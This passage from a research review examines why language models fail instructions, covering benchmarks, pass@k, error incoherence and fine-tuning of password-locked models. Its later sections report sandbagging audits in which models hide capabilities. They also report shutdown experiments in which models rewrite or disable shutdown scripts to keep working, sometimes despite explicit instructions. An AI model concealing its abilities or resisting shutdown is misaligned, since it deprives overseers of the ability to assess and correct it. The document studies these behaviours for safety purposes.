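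The benchmark's creators attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models stick to conventions they absorbed during supervised fine-tuning. The creators based their questions on habits they had observed in fine-tuning data, which gives this explanation some support, but they didn't train any model to test it. They cite the low scores of Qwen models that answer without reasoning first as evidence of over-learned habits, but the reasoning models went through post-training too. Pretraining text is also full of correct answers, commented code and paragraph breaks, so the habits could have formed before fine-tuning.

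Some of the failures don't look like habits. One prompt asked for three sentences with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude Opus 4 made no errors in the first two sentences and four in the last. A habit of clean writing would have produced no errors in any of them, so this looks more like trouble keeping count.

Other failures depend on what the instruction meant, which makes them closer to specification failures. In one Question Correction item, Claude worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, saw that the options were 25, 35, 45 and 55, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". The benchmark counts this as a failure, but the prompt had no instruction for what to do if every option was wrong. Reasoning may even hurt on such items, because a model that thinks about what the user wants could well conclude that it has to pick an option. In another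 item, the prompt banned "bullet point format" and GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list. The benchmark counts that as a failure too, although it is unclear whether the ban covers numbered lists.

The habit explanation fits the results better on Deliberately Incorrect Answers. The English and Chinese questions are translations of each other, but Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. Since the model can get easy questions wrong on request in Chinese, it presumably has the ability but lacks the tendency to use it in English. The translation or the judge could account for some of the gap. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32.6 in English and 13.6 in Chinese.

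The researchers also let five models answer each question 32 times and kept the best answer. Four of the five then scored close to 90 or higher, so the researchers concluded that the questions are within the models' ability. They are probably right about most questions, but the method inflates the scores, because a judge with 98% accuracy has 32 chances to pass a bad answer. If each failed answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly passed, a model that always failed would still get credit on about 48% of questions. Real judging errors are unlikely to be independent, so the actual inflation should be smaller.

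The benchmark is good evidence that many of these failures aren't simply due to inability, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning caused them. Showing that would require training two copies of a model, one with the conventional examples and one without, and comparing them.

### When added instructions spoil the task

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an added instruction makes a model worse at the task itself.

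The researchers began with problems in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints that the answer already met, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if the answer had 20 sentences and didn't mention metal, the new prompt might include instructions to write at least 18 sentences and avoid the word "metal". They then ran the model again with these constraints added and checked only whether it still solved the problem. The model's SustainScore is the share of problems it still solved, so a model unaffected by the constraints would score 100%.

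The previous section noted that a model may be able to follow each of several instructions but not all of them in one answer. This design deals with that difficulty because the model had already written an answer that solved the problem and met all the constraints. Qi and colleagues checked a sample of 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the original answer.

Every model did worse when constraints were added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 91.4% over the three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval and solved 77.1% of the coding problems without constraints, but with constraints it solved only 50.8% of the problems it had solved without them. Performance generally dropped less for larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 64.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 78.4% at 72 billion.

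Some of the errors are odd. When asked how many crabs three people had in total, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right number for each person but then wrote 40 + 36 + 46 = 86 instead of 122. This doesn't show that the model can't add. A coding problem required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it in the name of the main function, which then no longer matched the name the task had specified. It could have met both requirements by using the word in a variable name.

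To check whether prompt length caused the drop in performance, Qi and colleagues padded the original mathematics problems to the length of the constrained prompts without adding constraints. On average, the six models in this check solved 5.4% fewer problems with the padding and 10.6% fewer with the constraints. Qi and colleagues describe the drop from padding as negligible, but these figures suggest that about half of the loss in mathematics may have nothing to do with following instructions.

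The way they selected problems probably contributes to this. They kept only problems that the model had solved, and some of those were borderline. Almost any change to the prompt will make the model fail a few of them, and new successes can't offset these failures because the problems it narrowly missed were excluded. The same bias could affect any paired test that keeps only the successes, including the IFFR, but it is far too small to explain a swing from 96% to 4%.

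A further experiment varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16. The models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the decline in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and a benchmark that checked only for keywords would have missed it.

### Adding more instructions at once

Real prompts can contain dozens of instructions, and compliance falls as the number grows. Part of this decline is arithmetic, not a lack of capacity, because each added instruction is another chance to fail. Suppose a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, however many there are, and its failures are independent. It will follow all the instructions in 66% of its answers when there are 8, and in less than 2% when there are 80.

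*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and their place in the prompt. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from the five models broke at least one, whatever the format. Models that followed each rule 95% of the time would have produced much the same result.

The success rate for each single instruction is more informative, and it falls too. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints drawn from 36 types, all checked by program. With *k* constraints, the average success rate per constraint was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), so each extra constraint left about 92% of the previous rate. At eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of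 answers. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The real figure is higher probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones, and the strong ones supply most of the complete successes.)

Compliance depended heavily on the type of constraint. Models almost always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but across all the prompts they did so only 40% of the time, while they avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time. Compliance fell most for constraints that a model has to track throughout the answer, as one would expect if tracking draws on a limited resource. Size alone helped little. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters met every constraint in 11.6% of answers, and the version with 405 billion did so in 12.4%.

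Still, a falling curve doesn't have to mean a capability limit, because several other things get worse as instructions accumulate.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, scored the conflict between instructions in prompts with up to ten instructions and found that growing conflict was an important factor in the decline in instruction following. To that extent, the fault is in the instructions. Vasileva removed combinations that no answer could satisfy, but the instructions in a possible combination can still make each other harder to follow.

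A model may also produce no usable answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed some prompts that were possible to satisfy, and about half of those failures were refusals. Other models used up their output limit on reasoning. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, it moved from tenth place to second. Telling the models to plan first did not change how many constraints they could handle, and a second pass to correct the answer helped only a little.

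Kutomanov's review describes a project called RECAST, whose researchers noticed that existing training sets had no more than ten explicit requirements per example, and that models began to fail beyond about ten. They fine-tuned models on examples with many more requirements, and the models got better at following complex instructions. Since new examples improved performance, the original limit was at least partly due to the training data.

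Kutomanov tried to remove most of these complications. Each of his rules replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules can't conflict, a program can check every replacement, and the model has no other task. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A model's capacity is therefore not a single number of rules, because it depends on how densely the rules apply. These results are the best evidence here of a real limit on load, though they concern one small, old model, and nobody tried training it to do better.

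Individual instructions can also fail suddenly even when the average declines smoothly. *When Instructions Multiply* reports steady overall declines as the number of instructions rises to ten, but compliance with one coding instruction, about the number of characters per line, collapsed. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time on its own and 20% of the time when it was combined with five others. For Claude 3.5, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. If different instructions fail at different loads, the average over all of them will still decline gradually.

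The limits also change quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. As the number of words increased, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a point and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 declined in a straight line, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

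Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeats the test with newer models, all of which included every word at 500. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Beyond their limits, the models often failed in ways other than forgetting words. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts because the random words looked dangerous together, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Arize sells monitoring tools for AI agents, and including a word is about the easiest instruction there is, so these figures don't mean that a model can obey 5,000 rules of any kind. They do show that the 2025 ceiling wasn't a fixed property of language models.

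### What paired tests can separate

A paired test is good at ruling out a lack of task skill, and it doesn't require access to the model's training. The failure could still come from a habit or from an inability to carry out the unusual instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures show when a model fails but not why.

A researcher could narrow this down by supplying the solved part and asking only for the change, for example "The answer is 12. Return twice the answer." A model that fails this either can't double a number or doesn't understand the request. If it passes, and also solves the original problems, but fails when it has to do both, the researcher could let it write out its working. If it then writes "12, doubled, is 24", its earlier failures probably came from having to combine the steps without writing them out. If it writes "12" and stops, a habit of giving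 the original answer looks more likely.

Even then, the habit could be a data failure or an optimisation failure. A model trained on examples that always contain the correct answer could respond to every pair in the same way as a model rewarded only for correct answers.

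## Repeated sampling and brief retraining

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that breaks an instruction once may follow it the next time it runs the same prompt. Researchers can test whether the model can comply at all by running the prompt many times and counting the successes. If successes are rare or absent, they can train the model briefly on a few correct examples and see whether the failures go away.

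### At least one success in k tries

Suppose a model follows an instruction with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

P(at least one success in *k* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that writes exactly 180 words in 2% of its answers has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, 64% in 50 and 98% in 200. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, averaged over all the prompts in a test.

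Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a slightly biased estimate. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in the Codex paper. They generate *n* answers, count the *c* successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With one success in 50 answers, pass@10 comes to 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

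A high pass@k shows that success is possible, but a user who sends the prompt once has only the 2% chance of success. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models that both succeed 50% of the time on average. Model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. In ten tries, A solves 99.9% of the problems at least once and B still solves 50%, so A scores far higher on pass@10. Dragoi and colleagues therefore also propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If τ is 0.8, A scores zero and B scores 50%.

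Real models show the same gap between what they can do and what they do reliably. On the OMEGA mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) classifies a prompt as out of a model's reach if the model has at most a 40% chance of succeeding even once in 256 tries, which means a success rate of about 0.2% or less per try. Prompts with a success rate between 0.2% and 10% count as rare but recoverable. The paper says these thresholds aren't fundamental constants. For instructions, the right cut-off depends on what a developer can do with a rare success. For example, a developer could generate 50 answers and use a program to find one with exactly 180 words. Finding a tactful answer this way would be harder, because a program can't check tact as easily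 as it can count words.

### When chance alone could produce a success

If a model has any chance of giving the right output, pass@k approaches 100% as *k* grows. This matters most when there are few possible outputs. One set of OMEGA probability problems had only 30 different answers in its test set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem within 8,192 tries. Guessing at random among 30 answers gives a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k* between 2 and 32.

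Word counts have the same problem. Suppose a model is asked for 180 words but ignores the number and writes answers spread evenly between 160 and 199 words. It will hit 180 once in 40 answers on average, and it has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tries. A hit would not show whether it can control length. A better test is to ask for 150, 170 and 190 words as well. If the lengths change with the request, the instruction is having some effect, even if the model rarely hits the exact number.

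The baseline for a "no bullet points" test is how the model answers the same prompts without that instruction. If it writes plain paragraphs in 30% of its answers both with and without the instruction, it can clearly write paragraphs, but there is no evidence that it can adjust its format in response to the instruction. Instruction-following tests need this baseline more than mathematics tests do, because many outputs would comply even without the instruction.

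A run of failures doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. A strong enough habit could also keep a model from showing an ability it has, even over thousands of runs.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Repeated runs also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They split a model's error into two parts:

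Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the target, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around the target.

Suppose two models receive a prompt with four instructions, one of which is "no commas". Each instruction scores 1 if the model follows it and 0 if not, so the target is four 1s. Both models break exactly one instruction in every answer.

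| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction broken | Always "no commas" | A random one of the four |
| Average score on each instruction | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 75% |

The error is the average squared distance from 1, which is 0.25 for both models. Model B's average score on each instruction is 0.25 below the target, and squaring that gives 0.0625. The remaining 0.1875 of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues used this form of the calculation for coding tasks, with unit tests in place of instructions.

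For a single pass-or-fail instruction, incoherence gives no information beyond the success rate. If a model breaks the instruction with probability *q*, its error is *q*, its squared bias is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore 1 − *q*, which is the success rate. A model that breaks the instruction in one answer out of ten is 90% incoherent by definition, whatever the cause. Incoherence becomes informative when there are several instructions or several ways of being wrong.

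The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, and usually ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

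Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all of these settings. Difficulty could explain some of this, since models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs with more than the median amount of reasoning were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

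Hägele and colleagues conclude in their summary of the paper that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as very incoherent, while a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, counts as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective for it. He added that scheming against developers would show up as bias, because the model would consistently reach an outcome they didn't want. The objection about size still seems right, and reporting the error next to the ratio would address it.

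*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments also fit other conclusions. The comparison within questions partly answers this, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the scatter, since a run may have grown long because the model was already unsure. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises an objection more important for diagnosis, that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes and fixes.

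### Why consistency does not identify the cause

The consistency of a model's errors may not reliably show whether they come from a training flaw or a lack of ability, even though one might expect a habit to produce the same mistake every time and a missing ability to produce varied mistakes.

But an inability can also cause consistent errors. A model that can't count words may stop near 150 every time because answers to that kind of question are usually about that long. An ambiguous prompt can lead to the same wrong reading on every run, and a broken checker will reject the same correct answer every time. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the intended one. Only the second gap means that the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and the researchers believed there was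 little of it in their tasks.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because Althoubi changed how consistent the errors were without retraining. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same parameters. Althoubi ran two sizes of the model eight times on each problem in five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. Reasoning raised the rate of agreement in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 59% to 77% on multiple-choice questions with ten options.

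Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so its errors with and without reasoning came from different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and dropped one comparison that had too few of them. The increase in consistency remained in all nine others. The training history was the same in each pair, so a training flaw can't explain why one set of errors was more consistent than the other.

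This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherence, because the two studies measured different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning and also counted variation between right and wrong answers. A model could easily settle on one wrong answer when it reasons, yet alternate more between that answer and the right one when the reasoning runs long.

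Scattered errors don't prove incapacity either. A trained preference for lists might produce bullets in 60% of answers, which would look like scatter even though the model can write paragraphs well. The amount of scatter also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, it picks the most likely token each time, and nearly all the variation between runs on the same prompt disappears. Changing the temperature changes how consistent a failure looks but not what causes it, so consistency doesn't reveal the cause.

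The pattern does help in choosing a quick repair, because taking a vote among several answers can remove scattered errors but will keep a consistent one.

### Training on a few correct examples

Repeated sampling can miss an ability that the ordinary prompt almost never brings out. Brief fine-tuning is a stronger way to elicit it. A handful of examples contains too little information to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so if fine-tuning on a handful fixes the failure, the model probably had the skill already.

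To test this reasoning, researchers need models with an ability that they know is present but hidden. They create such models deliberately and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Good answers with the password prove that the model has the ability, so researchers can then test whether fine-tuning brings it out without the password.

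Brief retraining usually recovered the hidden performance with surprisingly few examples. For programming and mathematics, where each example is a long worked answer, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on.

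Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models of this kind. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that it recommended fine-tuning, which was the only method that worked on code generation. In their own experiments with eleven password-locked models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. (Above 100%, the model did better than it had with the password.)

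The UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues at FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder trial. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, that is, concealing what they could do. Two of the five were sandbagging, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 unless they received a password. One, code-named Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on computer-security exercises.

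When the investigators could train the models, they fine-tuned each one repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus solving a task from the test. Cedar's performance rose above its password level on every task where they tried this. Oak gained 35 percentage points on the security exercises, but the investigators ran out of time and found this only after the game.

The method was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models had been hiding their ability. Even with training, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a large gain didn't prove concealment. This matters less to someone diagnosing a failure to follow instructions, who wants to know whether the model can comply, because concealment is only one of many reasons it might not.

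### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

The main objection to the retraining test is that the examples may have taught the ability they seem to reveal. Oak's results make this a serious worry. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points and the single demonstration raised it by 35, so 22 points came from something other than the ability the password unlocked. The demonstration may have taught Oak something new, or brought out ability that the password had left unused.

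Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a higher score after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is not enough to establish whether training created a capability or elicited one the model already had. They ask whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic number of tries. If so, training may only have made it more frequent. If training raises a model's compliance rate from 1% to 90%, its odds of complying rise about 900-fold, but the model may still be doing only what it already did occasionally. Li and Liu expect many forms of instruction following and format control to improve in this way.

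The two tests work best together. A researcher should sample the model many times before training it, because compliant answers well above the chance rate make it much more plausible that the training revealed an ability the model already had. If none appear in thousands of runs, it remains unclear whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the awkward fact that a hidden ability and a missing one can have identical scores before training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs while it learns. For each training example, they record the model's loss just before it trains on that example. With a logarithm to base 2, the loss is the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer: 1 bit if the model gave that answer a probability of a half,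 3 bits if it gave it an eighth. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the fully trained model:

Excess description length = (sum of losses before each update) − *n* × (final loss on test examples)

Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and finish at 0.2. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after five examples, so its excess is 5 × 2.8 = 14 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, so its excess is about 140 bits. The second model had ten times as much to learn, even though both started and finished with the same loss. The measure is continuous, so someone still has to decide how many bits count as teaching.

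Two findings from Donoway and colleagues complicate the interpretation of brief retraining. First, one example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a model that improves after a single example may still have learned something new. Second, models learn the format of the answers early on, which produces a burst of improvement separate from any gain in ability. For instance, a model that could always count words but put its answer in the wrong field might improve greatly after two examples without any change in its ability to count.

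The most useful control is probably to test whether the improvement carries over to instructions that weren't in the training examples. Taylor and colleagues' results on noughts and crosses show what can go wrong without it. Most models came close to a perfect score after training on a single winning game, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Similarly, a model trained on five answers of exactly 180 words and tested on 180 words might learn only that answers should be that long. Training on 120, 150 and 210 words and testing on 180 and 240 would rule this out.

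In the password-locked models, improvements often carried over between tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on one category of mathematics problems and recovered the hidden performance on the others. They also saw transfer between programming and mathematics when both were locked in the same model. One demonstration of a science question also raised Cedar's score on the security exercises by 17 points. Oak showed almost no transfer from other tasks, although it certainly had the ability. Good transfer is therefore evidence that an ability was present, but a model that has the ability may still show poor transfer if its failure is narrow.

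Researchers can also give the same training to a weaker model that they believe lacks the ability. If it improves as much as the model under investigation, both models probably learned from the examples. Taylor and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for this comparison. One demonstration raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, and a demonstration of a programming task raised it by the same amount. A 10-point gain in another model on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the model already had the ability. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker model may have unused ability too.

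Researchers can also train on bad examples as a check. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's answers, expecting no benefit, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. For word counts, a researcher could use the same texts with the wrong lengths. Any improvement from this training would not come from learning to count.

In the 180-word test, a capability limit is very unlikely if the model sometimes complied before training, needed only a few examples, and handles lengths it never trained on, and if a weaker model gained much less from the same examples. The original fault could still lie in the training examples or the reward. Correct examples can even repair a specification failure. If they show that "no bullet points" also rules out numbered lists, the model learns what the developer meant even though the prompt is still unclear.

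A failed retraining test is harder to interpret, because the demonstrations may have been poor or too few. Password-locked models are probably easier to restore than ordinary ones, since their makers hid a strong ability behind a simple switch. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a small model from the start of its training, they needed two to four times as much data to undo it. Le and colleagues also tested a model organism that its makers had designed to resist elicitation. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, even though the model still scored within 4 percentage points of its original level when given the password.

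## Rewording the instruction and changing the setting

Unlike brief retraining, a counterfactual test doesn't require altering the model, which most users of a commercial model can't do. The researcher changes one feature of the prompt or the setting, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the failure goes away. If it does, that feature helped cause the failure, though perhaps only in combination with things that stayed the same.

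The test compares failure rates for the original and changed versions, and small differences take many runs to establish. If a model breaks an instruction in 40 of 100 runs with the old wording and 30 of 100 with the new, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The scoring also has to stay the same. In *Position*, which argues for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers under different judge settings, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A researcher who changed the prompt and the judge together could mistake a difference caused by the judge for an effect of the wording.

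### The shutdown experiments

The best-known dispute over a test of this kind is about whether models let people switch them off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems on a simulated computer, where they had to run a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A compliant model ran the command anyway and lost the chance to finish. A model that resisted might rewrite the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it, then carry on with the problems.

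*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of arguments about AI and shutdown, notes that the three most capable of these models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nothing in the prompt asked them to allow it. As Thorstad points out, this isn't surprising, because the models had been given a task to complete and no indication that the shutdown was anything but an interruption. It also isn't a failure to follow instructions, since the models hadn't been told to allow the shutdown.

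Resisting a shutdown is a failure to follow instructions only if the prompt asks the model to allow it. With that request in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When a clearer version asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. The rate dropped to 2% when the prompt added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". The highest rate Schlatter and colleagues found for any combination of model and prompt, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, was 97%.

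Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment in 2025 and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted the model as compliant only if it ran the fatal command on its next turn.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come, with a request to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the way to comply is to keep running the command | 100% |
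| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The third and fourth prompts also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models resisted because the instructions didn't make clear which of two requests mattered more, and that this environment offers little evidence of a drive to survive. The last row supports their view, since a model with such a drive should also resist shutdown after finishing its work.

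### Where the two accounts conflict

Both teams found that clearer prompts reduce resistance, but they disagree about whether clarity eliminates it. Differences between the two experiments explain some of the disagreement.

The studies differ partly in their scoring. Palisade counted successful interference with the shutdown. DeepMind's stricter measure also counted anything else a model did before complying, such as listing the files or trying to save its answers. So the 16% of episodes in which Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning were not all sabotage, although some included attempts to rename the script or make it impossible to run.

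The successful DeepMind prompt also made two changes at once, both ranking the instructions and explaining how to obey them. The researchers added the explanation after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether in a mistaken attempt to accept a shutdown. Some of the apparent disobedience was therefore an attempt to obey, and a prompt that only ranked the instructions might not have reached 100%. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when the team tried them in its own environment.

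A small replication gives some support to each side. A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, used Palisade's code to test o4-mini 100 times per condition. With a system prompt asking the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted, though zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The participant changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions together, so the replication shows that the combination works but not which change mattered.

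The teams also got different results when they warned models about the consequences of shutdown. Palisade's warning that the model would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested, whereas DeepMind's warning about deletion had no effect. The obvious difference is that DeepMind's prompt had already told the model that shutdown took priority. A clear order could override a mild tendency to avoid deletion every time, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a tendency.

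### Does a fix by prompt show that the prompt was unclear?

Critics of the DeepMind account replied that a new prompt can fix a failure even if the original prompt wasn't ambiguous. In their view, the model infers that it can't finish the task if it is switched off, and this outweighs a polite request but not an emphatic one. One critic compared the original request to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let anyone who comes for their pen take it. The critic argued that nobody would hide the pen and then say the instruction was confusing.

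Trying a clearer prompt is a weak test of whether the old prompt was ambiguous or the model gave it too little weight. Suppose the clearer prompt would fix the failure 90% of the time if the old one was ambiguous, and 80% of the time if the old one was clear but the model gave it too little weight. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so a successful fix would raise the probability of ambiguity from 50% to only 53%.

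Other evidence separates the explanations better. After some runs, Palisade asked the models to repeat their instructions and describe what they had done. Some correctly copied out the request to allow the shutdown, then reported doing the opposite. They hadn't simply lost or misread the sentence, though they might have misjudged its priority relative to other instructions. Another check is to add emphasis without adding information. One of Palisade's prompts put "YOU MUST" in capitals but otherwise made the same request as a plainer prompt. If capitals alone fixed a failure, missing information would be an unlikely cause.

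The DeepMind researchers also argued that the situation was confusing, which is a stronger argument than the one about wording alone. A request can be clear about what to do in a shutdown and still leave a model unsure whether the shutdown is real. Here the maths was trivially easy, and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic. In a third of the episodes in which Gemini didn't comply, it considered in its reasoning trace that the notice might be part of the challenge. With the advance warning, there were fewer episodes of non-compliance, but this thought appeared in 89% of them. How far a trace reveals the cause of an action is a separate problem.

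Training may also explain the resistance. A commenter on Palisade's results suggested that models trained on automatically scored tasks keep acting as if a hidden grader will score them. The commenter rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule, in which a model earned points for completing the task unless it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs each, and OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in one. Codex-mini had resisted in 47% of Palisade's runs when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished. The result fits the theory, but the scoring rule also made clear that shutdown took priority, and DeepMind's prompt produced the same rates without mentioning points.

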